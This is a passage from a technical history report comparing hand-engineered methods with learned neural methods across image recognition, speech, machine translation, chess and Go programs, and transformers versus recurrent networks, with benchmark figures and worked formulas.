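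AlexNet had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit reader. Its 15.3 percent error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained first on a larger ImageNet collection. Without that extra data, an average of five networks had an error rate of 16.4 percent, and a single network about 18. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is 16.4 percent against 26.2, a gap still far larger than any gain the older methods had made in two years.

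All the later winners also used neural networks. The winning error fell to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.6 percent in 2015. One researcher who trained for the task and then labeled 1,500 of the test images got 5.1 percent wrong. If that is a fair threshold for human performance, systems with hand-engineered features never came near it, despite a head start of more than a decade. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the test requires telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog.

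The long wait and sudden takeover match the pattern Adner and Kapoor expected in lithography but did not find. Hand-engineered features had almost stopped improving by 2012, and neural networks took over as soon as they had enough data and fast enough processors.

### Finding objects

Critics could still call ImageNet an unusual test, because most of its photographs show one main object and few other tasks had a million labeled examples. Object detection on PASCAL VOC was a harder test, because a detector also has to locate each object and the dataset was small.

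The incumbent was the deformable part model. It compared HOG features with one template for the whole object and others for parts such as wheels or legs, and lowered the score when a part was out of its usual position. Ross Girshick, who had helped develop it, switched to neural networks and in 2014 published R-CNN with Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, runs each through a network already trained on ImageNet, and passes the resulting features to a simple classifier.

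Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which rises when they find more of the objects and raise fewer false alarms. On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7 percent and the deformable part model scored 33.4 percent. An older system that picked regions the same way as R-CNN, but described them with hand-engineered features, scored 35.1 percent, so most of R-CNN's gain must come from its learned features.

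A further experiment showed that deep networks could also work well on small datasets. On the 2007 version of the test, Girshick and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed after ImageNet training and trained only the final classifiers on the new pictures. This scored about 45 percent, compared with 34 for the deformable part model. Training the network further on the new pictures raised the score to 54. Someone with a few thousand images could reuse features learned from a million, so in most of vision a shortage of data no longer kept hand-engineered methods ahead.

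### Speech

Speech recognition had begun to change three years before ImageNet, with good results on a small test in 2009. The article by Hinton and colleagues collects results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. In each case researchers kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. The table gives the percentage of words that each system got wrong, except for Bing, where it gives the percentage of sentences:

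| Task | Hours of training speech | Neural network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone conversations | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Phone conversations, second test | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | | 16.0 (far more than 5,870) |
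| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | |

On phone conversations, the neural network matched a system that had learned from more than six times as much speech, even though the older system also adapted to each speaker and made several passes over the recording. A better method could thus offset the data advantage of a company that had spent years collecting speech. The gain was much smaller on broadcast news, where the network made only 7 percent fewer errors than a highly tuned Gaussian system, compared with about a third fewer on phone conversations.

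The same experiments help explain why networks had fallen short in the 1990s. On the first phone test, a network with one hidden layer that took one frame at a time as input got 29.4 percent of words wrong, worse than the 27.4 percent for Gaussian mixtures. Adding five frames on each side cut the error to 25.7 percent, and arranging the same number of weights in seven layers instead of one cut it to 19.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from depth, which the single-layer networks of the 1990s almost entirely lacked.

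The older Gaussian systems also helped train the neural networks that replaced them. They supplied the labels from which a network learned which hidden Markov model state each frame belonged to. Hinton and colleagues report that the more accurate the Gaussian system was, the more accurate the network became. Sailing ships similarly supported steamers by carrying their coal, but that work gave shipowners a living for another thirty years, and labelling speech data brought no comparable income.

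### Translation and the amount of data

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) directly measured how much training data neural translation needed to overtake phrase-based translation. They trained a system of each type on the same English and Spanish text, repeatedly doubling the amount from about 0.4 million English words to 385.7 million. Philipp Koehn had led the development of Moses, the leading phrase-based software, so the phrase-based system was in expert hands.

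They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's output with a human translation of the same text. It counts what fraction of the machine's single words also appear in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ as those fractions,

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the human wrote "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine wrote "the committee approved a new budget on Monday". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and one of its five runs of four. The product of those fractions is 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2, so BLEU is 50. One harmless change has cost half the score. Because of this, BLEU says little about a single sentence,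 and researchers compute it over a whole test set.

| English words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| About 15 million | equal | equal |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

With the least data, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the input. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination. The phrase-based system could already produce a rough translation with the same amount of data. Over the six doublings from 0.4 to 24.1 million words, the phrase-based system gained about 1.4 points per doubling and the neural system about 4. Over the next four doublings, they gained about 0.9 and 1.35 points per doubling. The neural system's scaling curve, its plot of performance against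 data, was steeper throughout, but this helped only people with enough translated text. Fifteen million words is about 150 novels, each of which would need a translation.

Which system translated better therefore depended on the amount of data rather than the year, just as the choice between sail and steam depended on distance. In 2017 the neural system was the better choice for French and English, but a phrase-based system could still be better for a language with few translated documents.

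The amount of training text neural systems needed to overtake phrase-based ones also depended on how much work went into each. Koehn and Knowles added a much larger model of fluent Spanish to the phrase-based system, built from 2 billion words of untranslated text. With all the parallel text, this raised its score from 28.4 to 30.4 and cut the neural lead from 2.7 points to 0.7. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a neural system tuned for small datasets could beat a phrase-based one with far less text than Koehn and Knowles had found necessary. Their test used German and English, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the neural system's weakness with little data seems to have come from settings that suited large datasets.

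A better average score could also hide serious faults. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. A neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal ones, while a phrase-based system scored 10.2, which is also poor. A neural system trained only on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based systems tended instead to leave unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least see that something was wrong. The neural system also did worse than the phrase-based one on sentences of more than about 60 words or word fragments, because it left too much out.

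### A quick and cheap switch

Most researchers switched within two or three years of the first clear result. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, the year after AlexNet, the great majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Google was using neural networks for speech recognition on Android phones by 2012. The field's main translation contest, run by the annual WMT conference, had one purely neural entry in 2015, and it lost to the best phrase-based systems. Neural systems won for almost all language pairs in 2016, and nearly every entry was neural in 2017. Koehn and Knowles list Google, the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization among those that had adopted neural translation by 2017.

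A new recognition algorithm could use almost everything the old one had, whereas steamships needed coaling stations and lithography machines needed new resists. Speech companies already had recordings with transcripts, and translation companies had parallel text. Computer scientists who could fit Gaussian mixtures knew enough probability and calculus to train a network. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on consumer graphics processors that sold for about $500 each, and he published the code. People who used voice search on their phones had nothing to learn or buy, because the new system did the same job and they pressed the same button to use it.

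Shared tests made switching less risky. A researcher could see that a competitor had cut the error by ten points, download the software and check the result within weeks. A shipowner in 1865 had no such test and had to judge steam by how a few ships had done on other routes. Firms that had led with the older methods also survived more often than the tube makers did. Google and Microsoft replaced their own systems, and in 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed.

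Switching away from hand-engineered features was easy, and hardly anyone benefited from others continuing to use SIFT, so there was little lock-in. Easy switching also made the incumbents' lead in skill less valuable. The leading vision groups' main advantage over newcomers was a decade of experience in designing features, which was of little use once networks learned their own.

### The Bitter Lesson

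Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and error, generalized from such cases in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". His examples are computer vision, speech recognition, chess and Go. In each, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress eventually leveled off. The breakthrough came from search and learning, general methods that kept improving as computing became cheaper. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because most researchers preferred the losing approach.

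The argument assumes that the computing available to a single research project is roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge is the easiest way to improve a program. This built-in knowledge gives the program what this report calls a head start. The argument also assumes that computing becomes thousands of times cheaper over decades. General learning can use more of that computing, so it has a higher ceiling and eventually overtakes methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

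The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same month with "A Better Lesson", arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the system. People label the images and design the structure of a convolutional network, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

That assumption is a strong piece of human knowledge about pictures, and it helped the general method win by greatly reducing the number of weights a network had to learn. AlexNet's first layer has 96 detectors, each of which covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colors. That takes 11 × 11 × 3 × 96, or about 35,000 weights, because the layer applies the same detectors at all 55 × 55 positions. If every position had its own weights and took input from the entire picture, the layer would need more than 40 billion. No network of that size could have learned from 1.2 million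 images on the hardware of 2012.

Sutton's essay allows for this, since it mentions convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern networks keep. The disagreement is then about how much knowledge to build in. The translation results suggest that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce and matters less as data accumulate. Phrase tables did better below 15 million words because their designers had built in the assumption that translation works phrase by phrase. Even convolution later proved less necessary, when image transformers, which make weaker assumptions about images, caught up with convolutional networks by training on much larger datasets.

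The Bitter Lesson is therefore a more reliable guide to which methods eventually lead than to which work first. Someone who needed speech recognition in 1995 was right to choose Gaussian mixtures. Sutton's examples also all come from fields where data or computing eventually became plentiful, so they provide little evidence about fields where neither does.

### General language models and specialized translators

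The neural translation systems of 2016 became the established technology. They learned from parallel text and could only translate. In the 2020s, general language models, which learn from all kinds of text and can translate when asked, began to beat them. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) states in its subtitle that the era of large language models has arrived but translation is not yet solved.

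The 2025 contest compared 60 systems across 30 language pairs, and professional raters marked errors in the output for about half of those pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, did best overall and was among the winners for 14 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) adds that dedicated services such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task.

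The specialized entry Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for every language pair but one, but fell well behind the leaders when people rated the translations. Developers often train specialized translation systems with automatic scores, so the systems can learn to produce what those scores reward. In response, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system the following year, instead of first eliminating the weaker ones by automatic score.

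The released ratings from 2026 show the same problem on a larger scale. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a project that built its contest translations by choosing among several models' outputs, mainly by automatic scores. Human raters gave the translations chosen from GPT-5.5 or Gemini an average of 81.4 out of 100, within about two points of the six strongest entries. Those chosen from open models, usually ones specialized for translation, averaged 65.2 and trailed all six by 14 to 17 points. The two groups of passages were equally hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both. Yet MetricX, one of the automatic scores, rated the specialized TranslateGemma above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

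That comparison is partly between small and large models, so it does not show that specialization is a mistake. The six strongest entries include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also Lumen, apparently the translation-specialized language model in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026). Another, from the University of Amsterdam, used language models to write a series of improved translations, then to compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Much specialist work now consists of adapting or organizing general models.

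Machines have not clearly overtaken human translators. According to *In the Blind*, human translations were among the winners for only 6 of 15 language pairs in 2025, but translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first in 2026. The two years used different texts, languages and translators, and the best machines were close behind. An automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) placed the same kind of from-scratch human translation in the middle, with an average rank of 13.3. Whether machines have reached the human threshold in translation therefore depends on which of these measurements is used.

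The newest specialized models have narrowed the gap. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, includes scores on 20 of the 2026 contest's language pairs. Two sets of AI judges graded the output from 0 to 100:

| System | Type | First judges | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
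| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Specialized language model | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | Translation service | 60.3 | 59.2 |

The general models in the table reasoned before answering, while Tencent's model answered directly. DeepSeek's model was also one of the first judges, which may have helped it, although the second judge, an OpenAI model, ranked it first in this group too. AI judges agree with human raters better than BLEU does. In the contest figures that Tencent reproduces, the best judges scored about 0.83 for agreement and a version of BLEU scored 0.73. Still, given what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, the few points between Tencent's model and the leaders should be treated as weak evidence either way.

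The gap of nearly 20 points to Microsoft's service is harder to dismiss, and it shows a difference between language models and older translation services more clearly than one between general and specialized models. Tencent's model uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time, so it costs far less to run than the largest general models. Specialized models therefore have a niche in high-volume work such as games and image translation, even where a general model would translate slightly better.

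## Game-playing programs: why chess and Go went differently

In 1997 a chess program that judged positions by hand-written rules beat the human world champion. Programs that had learned to judge positions overtook such programs only twenty years later. In Go, programs with hand-written rules never came close to the best human players, and the first program to beat a champion, in 2016, had learned from games. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built the learning programs for both games within two years, using much the same method, so the two games must have gone differently mostly because hand-written rules worked much better in chess.

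### How chess programs look ahead

A traditional chess program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It gives a score to each position where it stops, then works backward on the assumption that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. The score comes from an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features that people have chosen:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

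Each φ measures something about the position, such as material or the safety of the king, and the matching w is its weight. In the traditional count a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A player with a rook against a knight and a pawn is ahead by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, and might lose half of that for an exposed king. The sum is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange, when one side has taken a queen and the other is about to take one back, so the program plays out the captures before scoring.

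*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey, puts the number of possible moves in a chess turn at about 37. Looking six moves ahead, three for each side, therefore means 37⁶ or about 2.6 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of them. Suppose the program knows that its first move keeps the game level, and then finds a reply to its second move that wins its queen. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it has to score only

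2 × 37³ − 1 = 101,305 positions

Looking one move further then takes about six times as much work. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played his program Belle against itself at different depths and found that each extra move was worth roughly 200 points on the Elo scale, although the gain shrank as the search got deeper. On that scale, a player who is D points ahead can expect to score

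1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent. Chess programmers could therefore get steady improvement from faster computers, while grandmasters helped them refine the evaluation.

### Deep Blue

Deep Thought, a program by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988. Its main developers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, in *Deep Blue* (2001), credit the win to a single-chip search engine, many such chips working in parallel, deeper searches of critical lines and a complex evaluation function. The machine could examine about 200 million positions a second.

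Six games are a small sample, and Kasparov lost the last one after a mistake in the opening. But in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Even if we use that later date, programs with hand-written evaluation reached the level of a human champion eleven years before a learned one overtook them.

Learned evaluation was hardly a realistic alternative in 1997. DeepMind later used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the training games for its chess program. At peak speed, each chip performed roughly 90 times as many operations a second as the fastest supercomputer of 1997, which performed about a trillion, though the chip's operations were simpler.

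### Why the same approach failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives about 200 possible moves per turn and 300 turns per game. With perfect pruning, a program looking six moves ahead would have to score about 16 million positions, 158 times as many as in chess.

Evaluating positions was a bigger problem. Counting material works well in chess, but in Go a player who is behind in territory often has stones that will be worth more later, and a stone may decide a fight a hundred moves after it is played. The best hand-written functions evaluated Go positions about as well as a beginner. Shogi, or Japanese chess, suggests that size alone was not the obstacle. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible positions at 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10⁴⁷ for chess,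 yet hand-written evaluation worked in both. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰, but the program that eventually beat its champions examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had and evaluated them much better.

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones shows how far behind the programs were. According to the British Go Journal's *AlphaGo*, very strong players could beat programs in 1998 after giving them 25 to 30 stones. A million-dollar prize for a program that could win without a handicap expired unclaimed.

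### Random games as an evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs adopted from 2006, made a hand-written evaluation unnecessary. To judge a position, the program plays many games from it to the end with partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. The rules determine who has won a finished game, so programmers don't have to specify what makes an unfinished position good.

The program also builds a tree of the moves it has tried. In each round it follows the most promising moves down the tree, plays a random game from the end of that path, adds one new position to the tree, and updates the win counts along the path. A common rule for choosing a move is to take the one with the highest value of

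W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

N is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is how many of those games it won, T is the total number of trials for all moves from that position, and C sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 games, move B has won 5 of 10, and C is 0.5. A's win rate plus its exploration bonus is 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71, and B's is 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the program tries B next. If B is still winning only half its games after 100 trials, the two bonuses are equal and the program returns to A.

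Amateur Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. The best programs before 2006 had reached 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By the 2012 survey, a program named Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher. In 2008 a program that received a nine-stone handicap beat a professional, and in 2013 a program with four stones beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional of the highest rank.

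Then progress slowed. *Computer Go*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 2014 match without a handicap in which Crazy Stone, another leading program, won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match to a 6-dan amateur. The established approach to Go now played far better than hand-written evaluation ever had, but it was still much weaker than a professional.

### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks. A policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. It was trained on 30 million positions from games played on a Go server, and it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system.

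DeepMind then had a copy of that network play against earlier versions of itself and strengthened the moves that led to wins. The researchers also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because neighboring positions in a game are nearly identical. They solved this by having the improved copy play 30 million new games and training the value network on a single position from each.

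During a game, AlphaGo scored each new position in the tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, partly random game. Silver and colleagues removed the parts in turn to see how much each mattered. All the programs in this table had about five seconds a move:

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
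| AlphaGo without the random games | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

The random games, a method AlphaGo took from earlier Go programs, added more to its strength than the new value network did. AlphaGo was as much a hybrid of the old and new methods as a replacement for the old ones, but adding either of its neural networks to the older search was enough to beat Crazy Stone.

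AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone head start. In October 2015 a larger version, running on many machines, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Lee was no longer ranked first in the world, but Ke Jie was when AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in 2017, a result listed in the University of Alberta's history of computer Go.

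### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and never saw a human game. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, one network both suggests moves and predicts the winner, and the program no longer plays random games to the end to judge positions. Tree search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone, so training pushes the network toward the moves the search found. The network is also trained to predict who won. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

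After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 specialized chips while the older program used 48. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day.

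The absence of human games accounts for less of the 100–0 score than it may appear to. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master had a similar design but learned partly from human games and hand-designed features. In a later test, Master was rated 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days, so most of the improvement had already appeared in a program that used human data. The larger AlphaGo Zero still beat Master by 89 games to 11.

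### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind next applied almost the same program to chess, shogi and Go under the name AlphaZero. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers had been improving for years and that still used alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. During those hours 5,000 chips generated its games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

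Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces the complaints of Tord Romstad, one of the program's original developers. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its programmed ability to save time for difficult positions. He also said that the version was a year old and ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested. Others pointed out that it had too little memory to store positions it had already analyzed.

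DeepMind answered most of this in its full paper a year later. As chess24 reported, the new match had 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish used the settings from its tournament victories, including 32 times as much memory as before, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero scored 64 percent in the first match, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57.45 percent in the second, equivalent to a lead of 52. The critics were probably right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's lead, although longer thinking time also produces more draws, which would shrink the lead even without the other changes. They were wrong if they thought fair conditions would reverse the result. It is harder to say what equal hardware would mean, since AlphaZero ran on chips made for neural networks and Stockfish ran on ordinary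 processors.

### Stockfish learns to evaluate

Volunteers soon built Leela Chess Zero, a public program based on AlphaZero's methods. By 2020 it was about as strong as Stockfish. Leela won one major final that year by 106–94, and Stockfish won another by 53.5–46.5.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, but kept the alpha-beta search. The idea came from shogi programmers, who called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes the contents of only a few squares, so the program can do most of the calculation by updating its previous result instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

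The new version was stronger even though it examined only half as many positions per second, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games, and 89 over 40,000 slower games on more processors. Tests against a program's own earlier version tend to exaggerate improvement, but this was a large gain for a single change. The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network.

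The Leela team also helped the incumbent directly by supplying billions of positions, with Leela's evaluations, to train Stockfish's network. Stockfish's developers credited this collaboration when they announced version 14.

Stockfish has since pulled ahead. The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a 100-game final, in which the programs play both sides of each opening. Stockfish beat Leela in the 2025 final by 57.5–42.5, with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists Leela's scores in the six finals up to then, which range from 41.5 to 48. Leela missed the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat Reckless, another program that combines alpha-beta search with a small network, by 59–41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as Stockfish's twelfth title in a row.

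Leela is not far behind Stockfish. The two scored equally in the few games they played against each other in the 2026 qualifying division, and Leela finished a point ahead in another of the championship's events, *TCEC Swiss 7*, by doing better against weaker programs.

### Which came first at the threshold

Learned evaluation now leads in both chess and Go, as "The Bitter Lesson" would predict. In chess, however, it won as a component of the old program, whose search method has outlasted AlphaZero's in the top tournament. A prediction in 1990 that learning would produce the best chess program would have been right, but the first program to beat the world champion used hand-written evaluation. Chess programs of that kind could become much stronger than the best human players, so they had time to reach champion level before learning overtook them. In Go, no head start would have been long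 enough, because the best play that hand-written evaluation could achieve was far below that of the best humans.

Monte Carlo tree search complicates the Go case because it greatly extended what programs could do without neural networks. Given unlimited simulations, some versions of it would eventually find perfect play, so its ceiling depended on how much computing was available. A straight line through the nine-stone win of 2008 and the four-stone win of 2013 reaches an even game in 2017. That is probably too optimistic, since another program had already beaten a top-ranked professional with four stones in 2012, and Fan Hui was still rated nearly 1,000 points above Crazy Stone in 2015. But the older method might still have beaten a champion some years later, in which case AlphaGo came first because it arrived in time, not because the older method could never have done it.

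## Transformers: overtaking recurrent networks, then holding off challengers

Recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time, won the main translation contest in 2016. In June 2017 a group of mostly Google researchers published the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks in translation and then in almost all work with language. Since 2023, several newer designs have beaten transformers of the same size in direct tests. But the largest models that use these designs have so far kept some of the transformer's layers.

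### One word at a time or all at once

The most successful recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, as a summary of everything it has read. For each new token, which is a word or part of one, it calculates how much of the state to erase and what to add:

new state = f(old state, next token)

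The network can't process token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, and any trace of token 1 has to survive 999 updates.

A transformer keeps separate numbers for every token and connects the tokens directly through an operation called attention. It computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. In "The ferry was late because its engine had failed", the query for "its" can match the key for "ferry", however many words separate them. For a whole text,

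attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into weights.

This formula can be computed for each token without waiting for an earlier token's result, so a graphics processor can handle the whole text at once with a few large matrix multiplications. During training the text already exists, so the network can predict all 1,000 tokens at the same time, with a mask hiding the later tokens from each prediction. When a transformer writes new text, it still has to produce tokens one at a time.

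*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) also compares how much arithmetic attention and recurrent layers need. For a text of n tokens with d numbers per token, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With d at 512, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations in an attention layer and 13 million in a recurrent one. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and attention needs more operations for longer texts.

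"Attention Is All You Need" reported that its larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. Google's recurrent system scored 24.6 after the same amount of training computation, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that computation, after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors. On English-to-French translation, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the recurrent system's 39.9, but the larger transformer scored 41.8.

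### A gap that grows with computing

Researchers usually measure a language model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs matched transformers with the same number of weights on tokens near the start of a stretch, but had higher loss on later tokens. This would be expected if the LSTM's fixed-length state were the problem, since it has more text to summarize later in the stretch.

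A comparison by number of weights doesn't show what each network costs to train. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer. They first subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest followed a power law:

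remaining loss = A / Cᵃ

C is the computation used in training, and a is the steepness of the scaling curve. The transformer's curve was steeper, so the LSTM's disadvantage grew with the budget:

| Where they compared the two | Extra computation the LSTM needs | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times | Experiment |
| Remaining loss of 2.5 | 29 times | Experiment |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | About 77 times | Extrapolation |
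| Computing budgets of 2023 | 352 times | Extrapolation, for an early transformer design |

The transformer was already ahead in the smallest of these comparisons. If the two experimental gaps lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, the curves cross at a remaining loss of about 5.54, or a total loss of 7.44. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,700, which is far too low to be useful, so for practical purposes the transformer was ahead from the start.

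Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, and found that their scaling curves were almost equally steep. The improvements saved roughly the same share of computation at every size, whereas the saving from replacing the LSTM kept growing with size.

The 352 figure is much less certain than the first two rows. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and extrapolating so far beyond that turns a small error in the slope of either curve into a large error in the result. The LSTM was also a plain single-layer design, and nobody has spent years learning how to train large LSTMs well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used results from 230 published models and put the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, although Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60 from the same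 paper. The advantage clearly grows over the range tested in the experiments, but its size in the largest models is a rough guess.

### How a small test can mislead

The transformer was easy to recognize as an improvement because it outperformed recurrent networks in small tests too. A challenger that starts out worse but improves faster with scale would be much harder to spot. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as a transformer in a small experiment, but its relative efficiency rises 30 percent with each tenfold increase in computing. It would match the transformer only after a 440-fold increase, and would be 2.4 times as efficient after a millionfold increase. A laboratory that could afford only the first experiment, or one ten times as large, would probably drop the method.

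Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and advise researchers to measure how an improvement changes with scale. Most methods that lose small tests are simply worse, and anyone could use this possibility to excuse them, so it deserves weight only when the challenger has been catching up steadily across several sizes.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks had dominated computer vision since AlexNet's victory in 2012. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) challenged them with an almost unmodified transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and fed these in as if they were words. A 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 196 patches. The network has to learn nearly everything about how the patches relate, including which ones are neighbors.

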